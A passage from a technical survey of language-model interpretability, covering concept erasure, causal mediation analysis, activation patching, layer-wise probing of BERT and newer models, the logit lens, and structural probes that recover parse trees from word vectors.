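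The choice of method can change which layer seems to matter most. The LEACE study erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, and found that INLP did the most harm at layer 6 while LEACE did the most at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11, but only after subtracting the random control.

LEACE does so little damage that researchers can apply it to every layer of a model at once. *LEACE* used this method to erase part-of-speech information from seven decoders. The prediction error of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. In Pythia 12B the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, higher than the 2.66 that a model would get from word frequencies alone. A model that lacked only part-of-speech information should not do worse than that, so the erasure probably disrupted other computations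 too.

The guarantee also has a gap, because groups with equal averages can still differ in how a linear score ranks them (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026). If four nouns score 1, 1, 1 and −3 and every verb scores 0, both averages are zero, but three of the four nouns outrank every verb.

### Measuring how much of an effect passes through one part

Erasure requires a labelled property and shows whether the model depends on that property, but not which heads or neurons carry it. Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, addresses the question of which parts carry it. A drug, for example, may affect patients directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead them to take aspirin, which has its own effect. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the parts of a language model like the aspirin, as intermediates through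 which the input affects the output.

They studied gender bias in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 decoder. Given "The nurse said that", the smallest standard version gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4, a ratio of 0.14. Given "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. Let *y*(*u*, *z*) be this ratio for a prompt *u* when some component, such as an attention head, has the value *z*. The three effects of changing "nurse" to "man" are:

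$$\text{total}=\frac{y(\text{man},z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse},z_{\text{nurse}})}-1$$

$$\text{direct}=\frac{y(\text{man},z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse},z_{\text{nurse}})}-1$$

$$\text{indirect}=\frac{y(\text{nurse},z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse},z_{\text{nurse}})}-1$$

The total effect here is about 92.6. To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes "nurse" to "man" in the prompt but holds the component at the value it had for "nurse". To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps "nurse" in the prompt but gives the component the value it had for "man". A large indirect effect means the component can shift the prediction by itself.

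To test attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation depends on whom "she" refers to. Changing the attention weights of 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. They also tested neurons, by which they mean single numbers in the hidden state of the profession word. Changing about 4 per cent of these had as much effect as changing all of them. More than half of that 4 per cent were in the word vectors or the first layer. This is not very surprising, because replacing the whole word vector of "nurse" with that of "man" amounts to changing the word.

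The heads worked largely independently, so their separate effects added up to nearly their joint effect. The neurons were less independent. In the smallest standard GPT-2, their separate effects summed to 4.0, but changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3, so a study that tests one neuron at a time could miss most of what a group does. The results for BERT were mixed. In BERT-large, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one way of scoring the continuations but spread out under another.

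In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) used the same analysis to study how GPT-2 matches a verb to its subject. They switched the subject between singular and plural and measured how much each neuron, in Vig's sense, contributed to the choice between forms such as "confuses" and "confuse". When the verb came directly after the subject, as in "The athlete confuses", the indirect effects grew steadily towards the top layers. When anything came between them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the word vectors and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top.

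Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which works only for neighbouring words. Their evidence is indirect, because they found different patterns across layers but did not describe either mechanism. But Transformer-XL, another left-to-right model, showed the same split, while XLNet, which learned from sentences in many word orders, had a single pattern. Sentence types with similar structure also tended to share their most influential neurons, most clearly in layer 21 of a 24-layer GPT-2. Attention heads showed no consistent pattern, and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) notes that little work had examined how far different constructions share heads.

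### Swapping a variable between two sentences

Mediation analysis measures how much a component matters without identifying what it represents. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tested a specific hypothesis about what BERT computes. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where one word is more general than the other. Negation reverses the direction of entailment. "She is walking a pug" entails "She is walking a dog", but "She is not walking a pug" does not entail "She is not walking a dog".

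BERT fine-tuned on ordinary inference examples correctly classified 94.4 per cent of the pairs without negation but only 2.2 per cent of those with it. After further training on negated examples, it scored 90.0 per cent on negated pairs with new words. A simple algorithm can solve the task by storing the relation between the two words in a variable, then reversing it if the sentences contain "not". To test whether BERT did the same, Geiger and colleagues used interchange interventions, in which they ran the model on two examples and copied a hidden state from one run into the other.

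| Example | Relation between the words | Negation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving: "not holding plants", then "not holding flowers" | general to specific | yes | entailment |
| Donor: "walking a pug", then "walking a dog" | specific to general | no | entailment |
| Receiving example with the donor's hidden state | specific to general | yes | neutral, if the hypothesis is right |

Both original answers are "entailment", so a change to "neutral" cannot come from copying the donor's answer. The change suggests that the copied hidden state contained the relation between the words and that the rest of the network then applied the negation to it.

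Probes could decode this relation at 34 of the 36 locations Geiger and colleagues considered, so probing gave little guidance about where BERT used it. After a preliminary search, the researchers chose the hidden state of the changed word in the second sentence at layer 3, and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every pair of examples. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which every swap had the predicted result. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be below one in a hundred million. But the largest group covers under 4 per cent of the 2,678 examples. The search for groups was not exhaustive, so larger ones may exist, but the experiment supports only a partial match between BERT and the algorithm.

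*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gave the method a formal basis. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same result as changing the matching part of the network. The paper's introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. If the network starts by adding the first two, one location should hold their sum. Copying the value at that location from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should produce 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

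They applied this test to a harder inference task with sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". BERT scored 88.5 per cent on the task and an LSTM scored 46.3 per cent. BERT matched parts of a tree-shaped logical algorithm on much larger sets of examples than the LSTM did. Probes detected the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location tested, even after a correction for selectivity, but swaps showed that BERT used the relation at only a few of them.

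### How this became activation patching

Copying an internal value from one run into another is now generally called activation patching, and it is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability. Causal tracing, which researchers later used to locate facts in GPT models, is a variant. Vig's indirect effect and Geiger's interchange intervention, both from papers first released in April 2020, use this operation. Vig and colleagues measured the size of the resulting change, while Geiger and colleagues checked whether the result matched an algorithm's prediction.

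Several groups share credit for the idea. Finlayson and colleagues credit Vig's group with introducing mediation analysis to language processing. Geiger, Lu and colleagues mention earlier interventions for particular tasks, including the 2018 study that adjusted a recurrent network's states to correct its verb agreement. They name only Elazar's work, Vig's and their own as general methods. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later proposed the theory of that name as a foundation for all of mechanistic interpretability.

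Patching has a practical advantage over erasure because it inserts a value that the network produced for some input. That value may still be an unnatural match for the rest of the sentence, as when a hidden state from a sentence about dogs is inserted into one about plants.

### When any network matches any algorithm

The early interchange experiments copied whole hidden states, but a variable may occupy only part of a hidden state and be spread over many of its numbers. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore introduced distributed alignment search. This method learns a rotation of the hidden state, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs, and rotates the result back.

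A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak conditions, allowing any reversible map makes it possible to match any network to any algorithm. One condition is that different inputs lead to different hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues had assumed the same in their proof that BERT contains no more information than its input. Roughly, if a hidden state identifies the whole input, a sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm's variables from it, whether or not the network does.

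Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on a task in which a model has to supply "Mary" after text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". With non-linear maps, language models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm in 100 per cent of swaps. The smallest trained models in the Pythia series also matched it, although they cannot do the task.

This is the dispute over probe complexity again, because a flexible map, like a large probe, can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the assumption that networks encode variables linearly, and there is growing evidence that they do not always. The objection does not apply to experiments that copy a whole hidden state or a single head's attention weights, because they use no trained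 map.

Sutter and colleagues did find that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. Voita and Titov's code lengths were likewise shorter for trained networks. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in a map in exchange for accuracy.

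## In what order linguistic information appears across the layers

Researchers can train the same probe on each layer of BERT to see where a property is easiest to find. The best-known result, from 2019, is that BERT follows the order of the classical NLP pipeline, from parts of speech in the lower layers to coreference in the upper ones. Later studies of BERT and several larger models support a rough trend from the form of words to their meaning, but not a series of separate steps, each with its own layers.

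### Eight tasks in one format

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick used edge probing, which puts many kinds of linguistic annotation into the same format. The probe receives only the hidden states of one or two spans (stretches of text) and predicts a label. Five of the eight tasks are steps of the classical pipeline. The other three cover constituents (types of phrase), proto-roles (properties of a participant, such as whether it acted on purpose) and relations between two nouns.

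They measured the position of each task in two ways. The first gives the probe a weighted mixture of all the layers:

$$h_i=\gamma\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}s^{(\ell)}h_i^{(\ell)},\qquad s=\text{softmax}(a)$$

Here *hᵢ*⁽ˡ⁾ is the hidden state of token *i* at layer ℓ, where layer 0 is the word vectors, and *L* is the number of layers, 24 in BERT-large. The list *a* has one number per layer, and *γ* scales the result. The probe learns both during training. Because the weights *s* add up to 1, they have an average layer number, which Tenney and colleagues call the centre of gravity:

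$$E_s[\ell]=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\ell\cdot s^{(\ell)}$$

For the second measure they trained a series of probes. The first could use only layer 0, the next layers 0 and 1, and so on to the top. The gain Δ⁽ˡ⁾ is the improvement in score when the probe gets access to layer ℓ, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

$$E_\Delta[\ell]=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\cdot\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

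Take a network with four layers and some invented scores:

| Highest layer available | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on task A | 70 | 80 | 88 | 90 | 90 |
| Score on task B | 50 | 52 | 58 | 66 | 70 |

Task A's gains at layers 1 to 4 are 10, 8, 2 and 0, so its expected layer is (1×10 + 2×8 + 3×2 + 4×0) / 20 = 1.6. Task B's gains are 2, 6, 8 and 4, for an expected layer of 2.7. Both tasks improve by 20 points in total, but more of task B's gain comes from the higher layers.

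These are the results for BERT-large, with an example of each task:

| Task | Example from "Maria sold her car to a neighbour" | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | "sold" is a verb | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Constituents | "her car" is a noun phrase | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| Entities | "Maria" is a person | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Dependencies | "car" is the object of "sold" | 5.7 | 13.8 |
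| Semantic roles | "to a neighbour" is the recipient | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Relations | "neighbour" is the destination of "car" | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| Coreference | "her" refers to "Maria" | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| Proto-roles | Maria acted on purpose | 9.9 | 12.7 |

The order of the tasks by expected layer is close to that of the pipeline, except that entities come before dependencies. The expected layers are also low for a 24-layer network, because the first few layers bring most of the improvement on every task. Tenney and colleagues suggest that simple cues are enough to solve many examples.

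The centres of gravity are much closer together. Equal weights on all layers would put the centre of gravity at 12, and those for relations and proto-roles are not far from that. Tenney and colleagues found that the weights for syntactic tasks concentrate on a few layers, while information about meaning is spread over almost the whole network.

"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" follows single sentences through the smaller BERT-base. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", probes with access to only the lower layers label "Toronto" as a place. Once probes with access to more layers identify it as the thing "smoked", meaning defeated, the label changes to organisation, because Toronto is a sports team here. A classical pipeline cannot make this correction, because it fixes the entity label before it looks for semantic roles. However, each layer has a separately trained probe, so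 some label changes may come from the probes and not from BERT.

### Agreement on the trend, disagreement on tagging

The idea of an order across layers is older than BERT. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters et al., 2018) compared recurrent, convolutional and transformer language models. In all three, the lower layers were best for local syntax, such as parts of speech, and the upper layers for coreference.

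Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, probed BERT-base with ten tasks about whole sentences. They described the result as surface information at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The layers with the highest scores were:

| Level | Task | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Length of the sentence | 3 |
| Surface | Which word from a list it contains | 4 |
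| Syntax | Depth of the parse tree | 6 |
| Syntax | Sequence of its main phrases | 7 |
| Syntax | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 9 |
| Semantics | Whether the subject is singular or plural | 6 |
| Semantics | Whether the object is singular or plural | 7 |
| Semantics | Tense of the main verb | 9 |
| Semantics | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | 9 |
| Semantics | Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | 12 |

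The two surface tasks clearly come first. The syntactic and semantic tasks overlap almost completely, except for the last task. Labeling number and tense as semantic is also debatable, since they are arguably matters of grammar.

Rogers and colleagues point out that findings on the simplest tasks conflict. Tenney and colleagues placed part-of-speech tagging in the early layers, and Jawahar and colleagues found the lower layers more useful for chunking (dividing a sentence into short phrases). But *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu et al., 2019) reported the best results for both tasks from the middle layers of BERT-base and BERT-large.

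The studies used different tasks and data, but their results on tagging also conflict partly because they measured different things. Liu's group looked for the layer with the highest score, while Tenney's averaged over the layers where the score improved. In the invented example, task A has an expected layer of 1.6, although its score keeps rising until layer 3. Tagging could likewise improve most in the first layers and still peak in the middle.

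### Long spans and short spans

Tasks also differ in how far apart the relevant words are. An entity is usually a few words long, while a pronoun may be far from the name it refers to. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) tested how much this distance affects the order. They reproduced the original pattern on BERT-base with seven of the tasks, then sorted the test examples by context length, the distance from the first to the last word that the probe has to label.

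For four of the tasks, including coreference and dependencies, the expected layer rose as longer examples were added. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities at every length, but they could still appear to come later if the dependencies in the test data were longer. With invented numbers, suppose that dependencies have an expected layer of 2 for short spans and 5 for long ones, and entities 3 and 6. If every dependency in the test data is long and every entity short, dependencies average 5 and entities 3, which reverses the order. The table for BERT-large also has dependencies after entities, possibly for the same reason.

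Giving two tasks the same distribution of context lengths changed the gap between their expected layers by as much as 1.24 layers. By choosing the lengths freely for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven tasks, including one that puts semantic roles before entities. Context length cannot explain everything, since some pairs of tasks kept their order whatever the lengths. But the order found in a single dataset depends partly on that dataset.

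### Other languages and other training tasks

Most of these studies used English. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, probed BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and multilingual BERT, which Google trained on 104 languages. On four Dutch tasks, both models roughly followed the pipeline order. The useful layers came earlier in multilingual BERT. In both models, the weights peaked between layers 5 and 9 and then fell, probably because the last layers have to turn the hidden states back into predictions of particular word pieces.

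De Vries and colleagues then looked more closely at part-of-speech tagging, supposedly a single early step. They trained a probe on each of the 13 levels of both models, and all 26 probes were correct for 85 per cent of the words. On the 1,720 harder words, scores for determiners, pronouns and other small, fixed classes rose for about six layers and then levelled off. Scores for verbs kept improving for longer than those for nouns. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognise in the later layers, so no single layer was best for tagging as a whole.

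Where linguistic information appears also depends on the training task. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) compared BERT with XLNet and with ELECTRA, a model trained to detect which words in a text another network has replaced. Linguistic information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that models trained to reproduce words lose some of this information near the top layers, whereas detecting replaced words requires information about context through the last layer.

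Fayyaz and colleagues also found a flaw in the centre of gravity. A layer with short vectors needs a larger weight to contribute the same amount to the mixture. For example, a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2 contributes as much as a weight of 0.05 on a vector of length 20. In XLNet the word vectors are far shorter than the hidden states above them, and an earlier study had taken their large weight as a sign that the model relied on them. BERT's vectors have similar lengths in all layers, so the flaw affects comparisons between models more than the original result. They avoided the flaw by measuring Voita and Titov's code length on each layer separately.

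### Is it a pipeline at all?

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) made the most thorough criticism in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* They first tested the published numbers for Tenney's eight tasks. The expected layer correlates very strongly with the pipeline order (0.93, where 1 is a perfect match), but the centre of gravity correlates only weakly (0.32, which could easily be chance).

They consider the strong correlation misleading because an average is a poor summary of gains scattered across the network. A task that improved by five points at layer 1 and five at layer 19 would have an expected layer of 10, even though it did not improve there. In BERT-large, the largest gain came at the first layer for six of the eight tasks and within the first four layers for the other two. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) also measured what each layer adds to the one below, using two pairs of syntactic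 tasks, each made up of a simpler task and a more complex one. They found the expected order in only one pair.

Niu and colleagues compared the best layer for each of Jawahar's ten tasks with the order surface, syntax, semantics. The rank correlation was a moderate 0.60, but it fell to 0.27 without the two surface tasks. Differences between layers could also be tiny. Accuracy on tense, for example, varied by only 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11.

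They then built their own probe, GridLoc, which learns how much weight to give each layer and each word for each sentence. They trained it from 20 random starting points and recorded 30 rounds of training each time. The surface tasks again came first, and syntax and semantics were still hard to tell apart, with a correlation of 0.13. The favoured layer changed from sentence to sentence and from one starting point to another. For tense, the favoured layer had a standard deviation of 2.4 layers across sentences.

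The probe's choice of word was much more stable. In almost every sentence, it focused on the same word at all layers, and that word made linguistic sense, such as the verb for tense, the subject noun for the subject's number, and the conjunction for detecting swapped clauses. Niu and colleagues consider this a stronger regularity in BERT than depth. But the pattern partly follows from the tasks, since any competent probe for tense has to find the verb.

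The depth of the parse tree was the exception, and is harder to explain in that way. The probe used different words at different layers. On average, it gave prepositions the most weight at layer 3.2, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. It had no part-of-speech labels, so these differences must come from BERT's hidden states. They are also evidence against a pipeline, because parts of speech are spread over several layers instead of forming a single step as in the classical order.

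### The same question in larger models

Researchers have tested these ideas far less on recent models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on transformers' syntactic abilities and found that the field concentrates too heavily on English, BERT, and phenomena that are easy to test, such as parts of speech and agreement.

The broadest comparison is by Li and Subramani, who probed 25 models from BERT-base to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The August 2025 version of their paper, *Model Internal Sleuthing*, covers only two properties, a word's dictionary form and its grammatical form. The October 2025 version, renamed *Echoes of BERT*, reports eight tasks in English and concludes that the old order persists, with syntax in early layers, meaning and entities in the middle, and discourse later. The version published in July 2026, again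 titled *Model Internal Sleuthing*, covers only the original two properties, so the broad claim rests on the October version.

The narrower results look less like a pipeline. In English, a linear probe identified a word's dictionary form with 80 to 100 per cent accuracy in the first layers. Accuracy then fell towards the top, in one model from about 90 to 30 per cent. For grammatical form, such as tense or number, accuracy stayed between 90 and 100 per cent at every layer, so this information has no clear location. Li and Subramani tested intermediate versions of two model families, and both patterns appeared early in training.

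The order may also depend on model size. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, gave Llama models short texts such as "A church and organ" and trained classifiers on the activations. In a 28-layer model with 3 billion parameters, information about single items peaked first, then relations between two items, then analogies between two pairs. In an 80-layer model with 70 billion parameters, relations and analogies peaked around layers 12 to 16, faded, and peaked again around layers 25 to 33, which does not fit a pipeline that performs each step once.

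### From linguistic labels to the next word

Decoders also allow a way of comparing layers that needs no linguistic labels. In August 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, published *interpreting GPT: the logit lens*. The idea is to take a hidden state from the middle of the network and pass it straight to the output step, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$p^{(\ell)}=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\right)$$

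*W*ᵤ is the output step's matrix, and norm is the rescaling that usually comes before it. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer ℓ. In GPT-2, the early predictions were mostly nonsense. They became plausible in the middle layers, and the final answer often ranked first several layers before the end.

The method assumes that middle layers represent information in the same way as the last layer. It works less well for some other models, so Belrose and colleagues (2023) introduced the tuned lens, which first passes the hidden state through a small linear map trained for that layer. The map makes the predictions more accurate, but it is again unclear how much the map itself contributes.

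Lad and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, used evidence of this kind to propose four stages of inference in decoders:

1. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens, for example the pieces of a split word.
2. The next layers build up features of the text, such as what it is about.
3. Later layers begin to turn these features into candidates for the next token.
4. The last layers remove weak candidates and settle the final probabilities.

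The first two stages resemble the early part of the BERT trend. The last two concern prediction, which has no counterpart in the classical pipeline, and are consistent with the loss of linguistic information that de Vries and Fayyaz saw near the top of their models. Lad and colleagues treat the stages as overlapping phases. Models usually still work when researchers swap two neighbouring middle layers, which would be surprising if each layer needed the finished output of the one before.

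### Tokens that behave like magnets

In September 2026 Penn, one of the critics of the pipeline claim, returned to the question with new co-authors and a method that uses no probe. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) compared the direction of each token's vector with the lengths of all the vectors in the same text. They call a token such as "the" a repelling magnet if vectors that point in nearly the same direction are unusually short, and an attracting magnet if they are unusually long. The magnet's strength is the share of the variation in length that a straight-line fit to the angle explains, with a minus sign for repulsion, so a value of −0.8 for "the" means that the angle to it explains 80 per cent of the variation.

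They measured this on 100 English paragraphs in BERT, GPT-2 and three newer decoders with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In the early layers of all five models, the repelling magnets were mostly function words such as "the" and "was", with correlations as high as 0.8. The pattern weakened with depth, and many magnets switched between repelling and attracting in the middle layers. This suggests that the layers have some linguistic order that is not an artefact of probing. But a model can recognise function words from their identity alone, so it can separate them early without analysing the sentence.

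Removal experiments on fine-tuned versions of BERT provide more direct evidence. Liu and colleagues set the vectors of strong magnets to zero at one layer and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random tokens:

| Tokens removed | Part-of-speech tagging | Judging sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Repelling magnets, layer 1 | 6.8% | 61.1% |
| Random tokens, layer 1 | 74.0% | 77.9% |
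| Attracting magnets, layer 12 | 90.2% | 69.6% |
| Random tokens, layer 12 | 92.9% | 90.4% |

Early magnets matter far more for tagging and late ones for sentiment, which fits the trend from syntax to meaning. In a version fine-tuned to answer questions, the words of the correct answer were also repelling magnets, but only from layer 9 upwards. The removal tests cover one syntactic task and one semantic task in a single model. Liu and colleagues cannot yet explain why magnets form. They have not repeated the removals in decoders, where they could measure magnets only by feeding in each text twice.

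## Whether word vectors contain parse trees

Most of the probes described so far label a single word or a pair of words, so a network could pass these tests without representing the structure of a whole sentence. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested the stronger hypothesis that the positions of a sentence's word vectors reproduce its entire dependency tree.

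Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* describes a parse tree by the number of links on the path between each pair of words. In its example sentence, "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "store" and "was" are next to each other but four links apart in the tree. "Chef" and "was" are only one link apart, because "chef" is the subject of "was". These distances determine the whole tree, since two words are linked exactly when their distance is one.

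### From vectors to a tree

A hidden state also contains information about a word's meaning and position, so there is no reason to expect the raw distances between hidden states to match the tree. The structural probe therefore multiplies every hidden state *h* by a matrix *B*, the same one for all words and sentences, and measures the squared distance between the results:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

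Training adjusts only *B*. For each sentence *s* in the Penn Treebank's training portion, it compares the squared distances with the tree distances *d*ᵀ and minimises the total difference:

$$\min_B\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\,d^{T}(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\right|$$

Here |*s*| is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by |*s*|², the number of word pairs, keeps long sentences from dominating.

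Take the sentence "Maria sold her old car". Its tree has four links: "sold" to "Maria", "sold" to "car", "car" to "her" and "car" to "old". Suppose a trained probe gives these invented distances:

| Pair | Links apart in the tree | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| old, car | 1 | 0.9 |
| her, old | 2 | 1.0 |
| her, car | 1 | 1.1 |
| Maria, sold | 1 | 1.2 |
| sold, car | 1 | 1.3 |
| sold, her | 2 | 1.8 |
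| sold, old | 2 | 2.2 |
| Maria, car | 2 | 2.3 |
| Maria, her | 3 | 2.7 |
| Maria, old | 3 | 3.1 |

The errors in the ten rows add up to 2.8. The formula counts every pair in both orders, so the loss for this sentence is 5.6 / 25, or 0.224.

The next step is to find the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way is to go down the list from the closest pair and add each link unless the two words are already connected. This links "old" to "car" and "her" to "old". It skips "her" and "car", which are already connected through "old", then adds "Maria" to "sold" and "sold" to "car". Three of these four links are in the correct tree, so the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is 75 per cent.

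The spanning tree does not show which of two linked words depends on the other. To determine this, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to make the squared length of each word's mapped vector match the word's depth, which is the number of links between the word and the top of the tree. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

### Why the distances have to be squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than unsquared ones but could not explain why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues offered a geometric reason in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019).

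Plain distances cannot match a tree that branches. In the example, "car" is one link from "sold", "her" and "old", and those three words are two links from each other. If plain distances matched the tree, "car" would have to be exactly halfway between "sold" and "her", and also between "sold" and "old". "Her" and "old" would then be at the same point, although they should be two units apart.

Squared distances avoid this problem because of Pythagoras's theorem. Give every link its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Put the top word at zero and reach every other word by taking one step of length 1 from the word above it:

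| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| sold | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Maria | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| car | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| her | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| old | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

Going from "Maria" to "old" changes the position by (−1, 1, 0, 1). The squared length of this vector is 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3, which is also the number of links between the two words. In general, a path of *m* links consists of *m* perpendicular steps *e*₁ to *eₘ*, each of length 1 and taken forwards or backwards, so

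$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2=\lVert \pm e_1\pm e_2\pm\dots\pm e_m\rVert^2=m$$

where *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) are the positions of the two words. A tree of *n* words fits exactly into *n* − 1 dimensions. Coenen and colleagues also proved that for any power lower than 2 there is some tree that does not fit, however many dimensions are available.

Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a network could take a random step for each link and get almost the same result without carefully arranging the right angles. This makes the layout easy to build, but it isn't evidence that BERT builds it this way.

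BERT's trees also differ from the ideal, in which every link has a squared length of 1. In layer 16 of BERT-large, the average squared length ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the type of link. Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT's representation of syntax may have a quantitative side that dependency grammar lacks.

### How much of the tree the probe recovers

Hewitt and Manning compared ELMo and BERT with baselines that contain useful information for a parser but no parse:

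| Source of the tree | UUAS | Top word identified |
|---|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors, averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors, after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |
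| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 90.1% |

At 82.5 per cent accuracy, the probe would correctly identify 16 or 17 of the 20 links in a 21-word sentence. Its low scores without context suggest that it cannot compute the parse by itself.

BERT-large beat the untrained layer, the strongest baseline, by almost 23 points. But that layer has ELMo's architecture, and the comparison did not include an untrained BERT, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much of BERT's score comes from training.

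The tree takes up only a small part of the space. Reducing the output of *B* to 64 or 128 dimensions barely affected how well it recovered trees, although BERT-base's hidden states have 768 dimensions and BERT-large's have 1,024. Coenen and colleagues trained a similar map for word meanings, such as the different senses of "die". It did as well with 128 dimensions as with all 768, identifying the right sense 71.2 per cent of the time. A random map to 128 dimensions reached 69.6 per cent, so this result is weak evidence for their suggestion that BERT stores syntax and meaning in separate parts of the space.

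Hewitt and Manning point out that a more complex probe would almost certainly recover more links. They kept theirs simple because they wanted to test whether the geometry of the vectors matches the tree, not to build the best parser.

### Adding direction and type

Later probes also recover the type of each link, such as subject or object. DepProbe, which *Sort by Structure* (2022) uses to compare language models, adds a second linear map that predicts a label for each word. DepProbe puts the word most likely to be the root at the top of the tree, points all links away from it, and gives each link the label of the word it points to.

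In 2020, Chi, Hewitt and Manning looked for grammatical relations in multilingual BERT. The survey *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) credits them with a possible explanation of the tree geometry. The difference between two words' mapped vectors may encode the grammatical relation between them, so the differences between nouns and their adjectives, for instance, would all point in a similar direction.

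The polar probe, from 2024, trains for this explicitly. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, describe its objective as the structural probe's loss plus ten times an angular loss:

$$L_{\text{angle}}=\text{average over pairs of links of}\;\left(\cos(v,v')-t\right)^2$$

Here *v* and *v*′ are the mapped difference vectors of two links, with signs that depend on which word is the head. The target *t* is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 otherwise. Links of the same type should therefore point the same way, and links of different types should be perpendicular.

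The two parts of the objective can conflict. In "big old car", both adjectives have the same relation to "car". If both links had the same length and direction, "big" and "old" would be at the same point, but the tree puts them two links apart. The probe can't fully satisfy both parts of the objective in such cases.

### Invented words and misleading neighbours

A probe trained on ordinary text may rely on meaning as well as grammar. "Drink" and "coffee" often go together, so a probe could guess that they are linked without any information about sentence structure. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested this with invented words like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", where a reader can tell that "toves" is a noun without knowing what it means. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite this study as evidence that good probe scores do not carry over to such sentences. Some of the success on ordinary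 text may therefore depend on familiar words, although scores may also fall because invented words are unusual input for the language model.

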